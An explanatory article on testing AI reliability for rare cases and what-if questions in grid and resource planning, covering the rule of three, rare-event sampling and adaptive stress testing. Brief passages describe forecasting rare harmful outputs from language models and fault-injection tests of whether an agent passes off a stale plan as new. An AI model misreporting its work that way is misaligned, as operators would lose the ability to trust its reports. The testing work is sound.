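# How reliable AI is on rare cases and what-if questions in high-stakes resource decisions

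## What are edge cases and what-if questions in resource decisions?

Operators of power grids, water systems, hospitals and supply chains have to decide how to use scarce resources. A grid operator decides how much reserve power to keep ready in case a plant fails, and a hospital decides which patients get the last intensive-care beds. A water utility decides which districts to supply first in a drought, and a distributor decides how much stock to hold in case a delivery is late. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help, and how far they can rely on it depends largely on how well it handles edge cases and what-if questions. An edge case is a possible situation that is rare or unusual enough that training data and ordinary tests cover it thinly. A what-if question is about what would happen if some condition changed, such as if a plant were lost or an order doubled.

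Mistakes in these decisions can do serious harm, and having too little is often much worse than having too much. A grid operator with 50 megawatts of idle reserve pays for it every hour, but a shortfall of the same size can black out a large part of a city. An outage also harms a household that runs a ventilator far more than it harms an empty office. Many of the losses are permanent, because adding hospital beds next week doesn't help a patient who needed one last night.

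Three kinds of AI system are used in these decisions. Forecasting models use past records to predict quantities such as tomorrow's electricity demand, river flow or hospital admissions. Surrogate models approximate the output of engineering software in much less time. Language model agents work through a task in steps by calling tools. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent for power grids in which the user types a request, the language model picks the tools, and conventional software does the calculations. A forecast can supply a bad input, a surrogate can get the calculation wrong, and an agent can give the wrong problem to software that solves it correctly.

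### A two-generator example

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts (MW) and has two generating units. Unit A supplies up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and unit B up to 80 MW at $50. The operator wants the cheapest plan that meets demand. With a and b for the output of each unit in MW, the problem is:

minimize 20a + 50b, subject to a + b = 150, 0 ≤ a ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 80.

The objective is the quantity to minimize, and the constraints are the conditions on a and b. A solver is software that computes the best plan the constraints allow, or reports that none exists. This example is easy to solve by hand. The operator runs A at its full 100 MW and takes the other 50 MW from B, paying $2,000 an hour for A and $2,500 for B, or $4,500 in total.

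If demand rises to 190 MW, the problem becomes infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all the constraints, because the two units together can produce only 180 MW. Infeasibility depends on how the problem is formulated. If A fails when demand is 150 MW, the problem above is also infeasible, but the operator still has to act. Practical models therefore often include a variable for unserved demand and put a very high penalty on it. The solver then returns a plan in which B runs at 80 MW and 70 MW of demand goes unserved. An operator can use either a report of infeasibility or a plan that shows the shortfall. A normal-looking plan for 190 MW would be dangerous because it would hide the fact that some customers will lose power.

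Asking a what-if question about a plan means changing the optimization problem behind it. In *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026), a planner changes a coefficient in the objective, such as a fuel price, or a number in the constraints, such as demand, and solves the problem again. Real problems have many variables, many of them yes-or-no choices about which plants to switch on. Deza and colleagues note that the operators who clear day-ahead electricity markets have only 15 to 30 minutes to solve their problem. That leaves little time to re-solve the whole problem for each new question, which explains much of the interest in fast approximations.

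The loss of unit A is a contingency, a specific event that an operator plans for. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, defines the word in its *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) as "the unexpected failure or outage of a system component". In other fields, a contingency might be a broken pump or a bankrupt supplier. Engineers write N-1 for a system's conditions after the loss of any one component, and N-2 for its conditions after the loss of any two. The European Union's rules for operating transmission grids (published on EUR-Lex) include an N-1 criterion, which requires the elements still in operation after a contingency to cope with the new situation without breaching operating limits.

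The city fails a rough version of that test, since losing A leaves 70 MW unserved and losing B leaves 50 MW. When both units run, nothing looks wrong, but the system is in an alert state under the European rules, meaning it is within its limits but the available remedies would not be enough if a listed contingency occurred. A third unit holding 70 MW in reserve would cover the loss of either A or B, and if the reserve itself broke down, A and B could still supply 150 MW. The reserve would not cover N-2, because losing both A and B would leave 80 MW unserved.

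### Observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels by the information needed to answer them. He calls the levels association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates them as seeing, doing and imagining.

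Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. It is written as P(y | x), the probability of y given an observation of x. In the city's records, unit B runs at its full 80 MW only when demand has reached 180 MW or unit A has lost output. An analyst who sees B at 80 MW should therefore suspect that a shortage has begun or is close.

An intervention is a change that somebody imposes on a system rather than one they observe in it. The probability of y after imposing x is written P(y | do(x)). Suppose the operator orders B up to 80 MW on an ordinary 150 MW day. Unit A drops back to 70 MW and the hourly bill rises from $4,500 to $5,400, but no shortage follows. A model that had learned only the correlation between B's output and shortages would wrongly predict one, and more records of the same sort would not fix the error. In Pearl's example, a firm cannot infer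 the effect of doubling a price from its sales data, because customers may react differently than they did when the price rose under other market conditions.

This matters for forecasting models, which learn from records. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* pairs the level of seeing with ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning, and the level of doing with multi-armed bandits, which are programs that learn by trying options and noting the reward. Its table lists no machine-learning counterpart for imagining. Grid operators can rarely learn by trying options, because they cannot black out a city to see what happens. They use simulators and solvers instead. These explicitly model how the parts of the system affect one another, so an engineer can remove unit A in software while the real one keeps running.

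A counterfactual is a what-if question about a case that has already happened, and the answer has to keep fixed what people know about that case. Pearl writes it as P(y_x | x', y'), which is the probability that y would have occurred if x had occurred, given that x' and y' actually occurred.

### The three steps of a counterfactual

Suppose unit A failed yesterday, unit B ran at its full 80 MW, and 60 MW of demand went unserved. Would a 50 MW reserve have prevented the shortage? In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) gives a three-step procedure for answering such questions: abduction, action and prediction.

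1. Infer the hidden conditions (abduction). B supplied 80 MW and 60 MW went unserved, so demand must have been 140 MW.
2. Change one thing (action). Add the 50 MW reserve, and leave A's failure and the 140 MW of demand as they were.
3. Recompute (prediction). B and the reserve together supply 130 MW, so 10 MW would still have gone unserved.

Someone who skipped the inference and used the usual demand of 150 MW would answer 20 MW, which is correct for a day with usual demand but not for the day in question. In Pearl's formal version, u stands for the background conditions the model does not explain, and e for the evidence about the case. Abduction updates the probabilities P(u) to P(u | e). Action replaces the equation for the altered variable with a fixed value, and prediction computes the outcome in the altered model.

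*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the lower levels use parts of the same procedure. The procedure answers a question about observation if the action step is left out, and one about intervention if the abduction step is left out. If the operator asks what would happen if A failed tomorrow with a 50 MW reserve standing by, there is no outcome yet to reason back from. If the forecast puts demand between 120 and 160 MW, the answer is a range from 0 to 30 MW unserved.

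How much an observed outcome changes the answer to a what-if question depends on how the hidden conditions are related. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) describes a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen, each independently present with probability one half. If somebody intervenes and strikes a match, a fire follows half the time. If there was no fire, three equally likely combinations remain (no match and no oxygen, a match alone, oxygen alone). Only one of them includes oxygen, so striking a match would have started a fire with probability one third. Pearl then supposes that match and oxygen are always present together or absent together. In that case, the lack of a fire means both were absent, so the probability falls to zero, while the probability of a fire after an intervention with no outcome observed is still one half.

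A reserve generator can be in the same position as the match. It may start without trouble on most days, but if it burns gas from the pipeline whose rupture stopped unit A, it would not have run yesterday and all 60 MW would have gone unserved. The answer of 10 MW assumes that whatever stopped A would not have stopped the reserve. Observational data alone cannot settle a counterfactual, so an engineer reviewing the incident would need to know how the two units get their fuel.

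### Foreseen events and events nobody listed

Unit A rarely fails, but the operator knows it could and can work out the consequences beforehand. Grid rules require a contingency list, the set of events that operators simulate to check that the system stays within its limits. The regulation on EUR-Lex sorts contingencies into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection, such as one line or one generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as a ruptured pipeline that takes out both unit A and the reserve. An out-of-range contingency is either several simultaneous losses without a common cause or a loss of generation larger than the reference incident. The reference incident is the largest sudden gap between generation and demand that planners consider when they size the reserves that contain changes in the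 grid's frequency, though larger gaps are possible.

Operators can't simulate an event that nobody has thought of. Carmakers have had to face this problem in automated driving, where much of the vocabulary comes from. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the safety standard ISO 21448 sorts operating scenarios by whether they are safe and whether designers know of them in advance. A contingency on an operator's list is known, whether or not the system survives it. The troublesome scenarios are those that are both unknown and unsafe. The standard allows for situations that designers had no training data for, and sets out a process for reducing their number and effects.

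Longer lists help only up to a point. People can describe scenarios in words and set plausible ranges, but according to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), they cannot write out a comprehensive set of concrete edge cases by hand because there are too many possible combinations. For example, a grid with 1,000 components can lose one component in 1,000 ways, two in 499,500 ways and three in more than 166 million ways, even before weather and demand are varied.

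*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) reports that a unified definition of "edge case" is hard to find. Under one proposal in that survey, an edge case is an extreme value of a single parameter, and a "corner case" is a combination of normal values that together produce a rare situation. By these definitions, record electricity demand would be an edge case, while a fairly warm day with one generating unit in maintenance and the river too low to cool another would be a corner case. The distinction matters little for resource decisions, since training data are scarce for both and the broad definition of "edge case" covers both.

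How rare a case is also depends on how many systems are counted. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) cites a definition of "rare" that covers situations that nobody documented at the design stage but that happen often enough to be a problem across a whole deployed fleet. A fault that occurs once every fifty years at one pumping station will occur about twenty times a year across a thousand stations running the same software. Not every rare situation is harmful, and the cases worth the most effort are both rare and dangerous.

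### Accuracy and reliability

A good average score does not guarantee that a system works well everywhere, so thin data on rare events matters. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, takes its definitions from international standards. Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, and testers usually state it as an average over a test set. Reliability is the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. A claim of reliability is therefore incomplete without the conditions it covers, which for the decisions described above have to include rare ones.

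Suppose a model forecasts the city's demand almost perfectly in 99.9 percent of hours and is 10 MW too low in the rest. About nine of the year's 8,760 hourly forecasts would be too low, and the model's accuracy score would be the same whichever hours those were. On a mild night with demand near 120 MW, nobody would notice the error, because the two units have about 60 MW to spare. In a heat wave, the model might forecast 175 MW when true demand is 185 MW. The solver would then return a feasible plan, and 5 MW of demand would go unserved without warning.

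*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. An operator can route the particular tasks to a person, but cannot do this for random failures. The paper divides reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how much harm a failure does. It leaves safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would otherwise score well.

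## How much testing does a claim about rare failures need?

The simplest evidence of reliability is a run of tests without a failure, and how much it shows depends on how long the run is. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find out how high p could plausibly be after such a run, a tester sets that chance to 5 percent and solves for p:

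If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate, because any higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of hourly forecasts. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then requires about 47,000 trials.

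Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they also have to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, a log of demand forecasts with no recorded failures is weak evidence unless somebody compared each forecast with the demand that followed. The rule gives an upper bound on the true rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound even for a harmless drug.

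### Averages and storm hours

Suppose 1 percent of hours are storm hours, and a tester checks a grid model on 10,000 randomly chosen hours without finding a failure. The overall failure rate is then below about 0.03 percent. But only about 100 of those hours were storm hours, so the failure rate in storms could be as high as about 3 percent. A year has about 88 storm hours, so a model with that failure rate would fail two or three times a year, when the grid is under the most strain.

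To bring the bound on the failure rate in storms down to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 30,000 storm hours without a failure. Drawing hours at random would take three million hours, or more than 340 years of records. Testers can select only storm hours, but a region with 88 a year would still need more than three centuries to supply 30,000 different ones. Most of the cases therefore have to come from a simulator.

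### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago with much stricter targets. Rules for civil aircraft require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

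*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours. On average, it would take more than a million years to see a failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

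Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed bugs. If the fitted trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

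Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A system that takes one input a day could meet the same target with 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Many resource decisions come up once a day, so the exception could apply to them, but tests of slow systems usually take longer than that, and somebody has to check whether each answer is right. If each test took 15 minutes, which is how long some day-ahead market operators have to solve their problem, the testing would take almost 12,000 years.

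### Adding other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. For an observer who starts out with no information, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it will survive another t hours is:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. Prior evidence can improve those odds. In one simple version of the model, it counts as b extra failure-free hours, and the chance of running t more hours without a failure after t₀ hours of failure-free testing becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). But for an even chance of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test, b has to be 999,000, so almost all of the confidence comes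 from what the observer believed before the test.

It's hard to justify a belief that strong. A developer might point to earlier products built in the same way. If all n of them met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini find that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one alone, but not one strong enough to meet the aviation target.

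Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the common reading of the 1993 paper as setting a numerical limit. Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests, so doubts shift from the number of trials to the test software and the method for deciding which answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also now put more weight on stating how confident people should be in a claim. An engineer might be 90 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and a decision-maker needs both numbers.

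*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends setting out such an argument in a written "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. The case states what counts as a failure, which operating conditions the claim covers, what the tests found and when the evidence needs updating. Engineers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more safety must add separate mechanisms. Testing for a target of that size is feasible, since it takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

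### Estimating a rare failure with fewer runs

Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. If a system fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Getting that error down to 10 percent takes about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million event, that means 100 million runs. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. Two older methods reduce the number of runs needed.

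Importance sampling tests bad cases more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for it. Suppose storms occur in 1 percent of real hours, but a tester includes them in half of 10,000 simulated hours. Each storm hour gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each calm hour gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 storm hours and no calm hours end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, the tester would need about 500,000 simulated hours to see 50 failures.

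The method depends on knowing where the failures are. In this example, 5,000 calm hours without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06 percent in calm weather, six times the estimated rate from storms. If the model fails on calm days, perhaps because of a sensor fault, the tester has used half the runs on the wrong weather. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried importance sampling on small language models, using a search to find inputs that led to the rare output. Importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal scores, and both beat plain sampling.

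Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate how often the city in the earlier example runs short of power, a tester might simulate 20,000 days and rank them by spare capacity. The tenth with the least spare capacity set the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to those days, using a rule that keeps the mix of days realistic and rejects any change that lifts spare capacity back above the threshold, until there are 20,000 days below it. The lowest tenth of these set the second threshold, and the process repeats. If the sixth threshold is the point where the city runs short, the estimated probability is 0.1 multiplied by itself six times, or one in a million. This takes about 120,000 runs instead of 100 million.

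Each step needs a score that shows how close a case is to failure. Spare capacity works well as this score for a shortage caused by high demand, but it would lead the tester away from a software fault that occurs when capacity is plentiful.

### Letting AI guide the sampling

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with one learned from data. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a scoring rule measures how close those numbers are to those of known failures. The highest-scoring tenth of cases sets the next threshold.

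They tested it on an image classifier for handwritten digits, counting how often small random changes to an image made the classifier misread it. To get the true rates, they ran a million changes per image. They picked five scoring rules using 50 images and tried them on 100 others. The true failure rate averaged 0.40 percent, and all five rules gave averages within about 0.001 percentage points of it. A standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96 percent, and its average error per image was 400 to 500 times larger than that of the five rules.

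This is good evidence that a learned score can work, but failures at a rate of 0.4 percent aren't very rare. Plain sampling can estimate such a rate to within 10 percent in about 25,000 runs. SCARCE also needs labelled examples of failures to learn from, which an operator that has had none can't provide. Its mathematical guarantee covers only overestimates, although underestimates are worse for safety. Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5 percent chance of being 20 or more times the true rate, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far below the true rate it can fall.

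Weather researchers have used AI to help simulate much rarer events. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the French grid operator RTE, studied week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest. The researchers ran a physics-based climate model 400 times, starting each run in early July. At set times, an AI weather model forecast how each run would develop. The program copied the runs heading for extreme heat, stopped some of the others and tracked the weights needed to correct for this selection. The AI forecasts only determined which runs continued, and the physics-based model produced all the simulated weather.

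Lancelin and colleagues could check the results because their climate model needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times without guidance. The 400 guided runs matched that reference for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 unguided runs were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. For once-in-10,000-years events, guidance made the sampling more than 100 times as efficient by most measures, but only about 10 times as efficient when measured by the precision of the French estimates. When the researchers guided the runs by current temperature, the usual score, the results wrongly suggested that heat waves can't get hotter than a certain level. When the AI model had to produce the weather itself, its estimates were inaccurate even for events that happen every decade or so, despite 50,000 runs.

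### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each test query and use the highest values to predict how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set.

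The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely Claude models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances in response to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but some misses were large enough that the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

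A developer can still use forecasts this rough to see that a failure absent from 1,000 queries is likely to turn up in 90,000. But Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and did not study what happens when the sources differ. This matters for an AI adviser in a control room, because the questions operators ask during a blackout are unlikely to resemble the ones they ask in an ordinary week.

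### What makes the numbers wrong

These calculations rest on assumptions that real systems often break, starting with the independence of trials. The 100 storm hours in the earlier example might come from only five storms. If a model tends to either get through a whole storm or fail in it, the tester has five trials rather than 100. The rule of three is too rough for five trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 45 percent of storms.

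Dependence also weakens backup systems. If an AI planner makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and a second program misses one error in 1,000, we can't multiply the two rates and claim one failure in a million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the other, even if separate teams wrote them. Errors can also spread from one part of a system to the next. In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a poor camera image in a self-driving car can lead to a missed object and then to a wrong position. They warn that ignoring such links can understate the risk to the whole system.

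In their review of reliability engineering, Pan, Hong and Xie analyzed 479 disengagements of self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode, usually without a crash.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clear trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
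| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Pony AI's rate was almost three times Waymo's, even though it had the fewest disengagements. A utility that counts how often its staff override an AI system would likewise need to know how many recommendations the system made.

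Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but Pan, Hong and Xie could not distinguish this trend from no change after allowing for the extra variation in the monthly counts. The counts varied about twice as much as they would have if disengagements were independent, so 224 disengagements carried roughly as much information as 110 independent ones. The researchers also note that counting disengagements misses dangerous behavior that did not lead to a takeover.

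Updates are another problem, because test results apply to the version tested. Pan, Hong and Xie advise documenting every change to the model, its prompt or its tools and retesting whatever the change affects. Even a bug fix can add a new bug. If a supplier replaces a forecasting model every month and the old results no longer count, a month of about 730 hourly forecasts without a failure bounds the failure rate only at about 0.4 percent. The supplier can rerun old test cases on each new version, but if developers have used those cases to improve the model, passing them no longer shows how the model will do on new cases.

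Simulators can run as many trials as needed, but the results describe the simulated world. Lancelin and colleagues showed that their method reproduces the heat waves of their climate model but left open how well that model matches the real climate. This is hardest to check for extremes because there are few real ones to compare.

The error can be large for the city's generators. Suppose a simulator assumes that unit A and the reserve each fail on one day in 100, independently. Both then fail on one day in 10,000, and a million simulated days would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 10 percent. But suppose both units also burn gas from a pipeline that ruptures on one day in 1,000, and the simulator leaves the pipeline out. The city will then lose both units about eleven times as often as the simulation predicts.

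## How are damaging scenarios found before they happen?

An operator may know that a planning system fails in one storm hour out of 1,000 without knowing which hour. The failure rate helps in deciding whether to use the system, but fixing a fault or preparing for it requires finding a specific case where the system fails. Estimating a rate takes cases in realistic proportions, or weights that correct for unrealistic ones. A search for failures can ignore the proportions and focus on conditions likely to cause them, since one realistic failure is enough to act on.

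### Four methods on one small grid

The city in the earlier example has 100 MW from unit A, 80 MW from unit B and a usual demand of 150 MW.

Sensitivity analysis varies one input and holds the rest fixed. A shortage starts if demand rises above 180 MW, or if A's output falls below 70 MW while demand stays at 150 MW. The method is quick and shows how far each input can move before a shortage starts, but it misses shortages that occur only when two inputs change at once.

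Scenario analysis tests a severe but plausible case in which several things change together. Suppose a heat wave raises demand to 170 MW, and the river that cools unit A becomes so warm that A can produce only 85 MW. The city could meet demand after either change alone, but both together leave it 5 MW short. Scenario analysis can only test cases that somebody has already thought of.

Reverse stress testing starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. Suppose the disaster is 50 MW of unserved demand. If unit A is down, this happens when demand reaches 130 MW. If unit B is down, it happens at 150 MW, and with both units running it happens at 230 MW, which the city may never reach. The analyst would ask what could stop A on a day when demand is at least 130 MW, and would soon identify the gas pipeline as a possible cause.

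In fault injection, testers deliberately break something the AI system relies on, such as a sensor, a data feed or a tool. They might freeze the demand reading at 120 MW while true demand climbs to 150 MW. A planner that uses this reading schedules 30 MW too little, even though generator B has 60 MW idle. With a language model agent, testers can make the solver time out and see whether the agent reports the problem or presents an old plan as a new one. The generators work normally in these tests, so a search that varied only demand and outages would miss these failures.

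### Working back from an accident

Reverse stress testing gets hard when dozens of factors could contribute. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate part of it for aviation. The user names an outcome, such as a damaged aircraft, and can add conditions such as clear skies on final approach. A language model then proposes a combination of causes and writes an account of how they could lead to that outcome. The method draws on a NASA database of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. One report describes an emergency landing after icing, darkness, a failed flight control computer and a breakdown in communication.

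In a second version, an evolutionary search picks the causes and the language model only writes the account. The search repeatedly alters candidate combinations and keeps those with the most precedent. To measure precedent, it computes the share of a combination's single causes that have appeared with the chosen outcome in at least one report, does the same for its pairs, triples and so on, and adds up the shares. A combination of two causes that have each appeared with the outcome, but never together, scores 2/2 + 0/1 = 1 out of a possible 2. The search also rejects combinations that are too close to a past event.

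The score gives a cause that appears in one report the same weight as a cause that appears in a thousand, so it isn't a probability. Mascia and colleagues also judge realism by comparing each scenario with the closest real report among those they held back for testing. This is a sensible way to filter out nonsense, but it favors scenarios that resemble past events.

### Adaptive stress testing

When a system makes a series of decisions, the timing of events can matter as much as the events themselves, so adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, an older system.

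The method runs the system in a simulator and lets a search agent control the surroundings. The agent learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward:

1. The simulator starts from a realistic situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each time step, the agent picks a disturbance, such as a turn or a change in climb rate. Its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so rarer disturbances cost it more.
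3. If the run ends in a failure, the agent gets a fixed reward. If not, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.
4. The agent uses the total to choose disturbances for the next run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure has the highest total of all the paths that end in failure. Without the penalty for rare disturbances, the search would turn up failures that nobody could prevent. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car, which can always swerve into your lane at the last moment.

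The same scoring works for the city. Suppose demand reaches 170 MW on one day in 10, and on one in 20 of those days the river limits unit A to 85 MW. The agent's penalties for these two disturbances are 2.3 and 3.0, or 5.3 in total. Its penalty for demand of 185 MW, which occurs on one day in 1,000, is 6.9. Both paths leave the city 5 MW short, but the agent would settle on the hot day with the warm river because it is five times as likely.

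The agent doesn't need access to the system's internal state. ACAS X came as a compiled program that hid this state, so the researchers had the agent choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the agent can return to a promising point in a run and try a different continuation.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues counted a near-collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

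The agent was steering the aircraft toward each other, so the 18 percent isn't an estimate of risk. In almost six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000. Finding no near-collision in the other 82 encounters doesn't prove they were safe. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that a failure may be impossible from those starting positions, or the search may have missed it.

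The individual cases were more useful than the count. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so a pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft by then and climbed toward it. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting messages and then instructions to hold the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

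The researchers also ran two simulators side by side to look for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near-collision only under ACAS X. The reverse search found 39 paths that ended in one only under TCAS. A utility could compare new and old versions of a planning system in the same way, since an update can improve average performance and still break cases that used to work.

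Later studies extended the method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and more probable ones, than their baseline methods did. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a neural-network agent found more probable failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and did so more efficiently.

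### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one

A search agent has to learn by trial and error because it can't tell in advance which change would make things worse. Some AI weather models provide that information directly because they are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in any starting value would alter the forecast. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) uses these calculations to produce "gray swans", plausible extreme events that nobody has yet observed.

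Their model for a disaster was Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022. Their program ran a two-day forecast, measured how far the result was from a very deep storm near the place where Sandy came ashore, and calculated which changes to the starting conditions would reduce the gap. It made a small adjustment in that direction and repeated the process 1,000 times. This is gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks, but here it adjusts the weather and leaves the model alone. The quantity to minimize was roughly:

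(forecast − target)² + α × (average squared change to the starting conditions),

plus a term that suppressed noise in the first hour. The weight α sets the price of moving away from the real weather.

In the first 100 to 200 rounds, the storm moved from Nova Scotia to the mid-Atlantic coast, and after that it mostly got stronger. The final version followed a Sandy-like track and reached a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with Sandy's minimum of 940 hPa and 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast for Fiona. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a trough in the jet stream that then merged with it. Four other hurricanes also became Sandy-like storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

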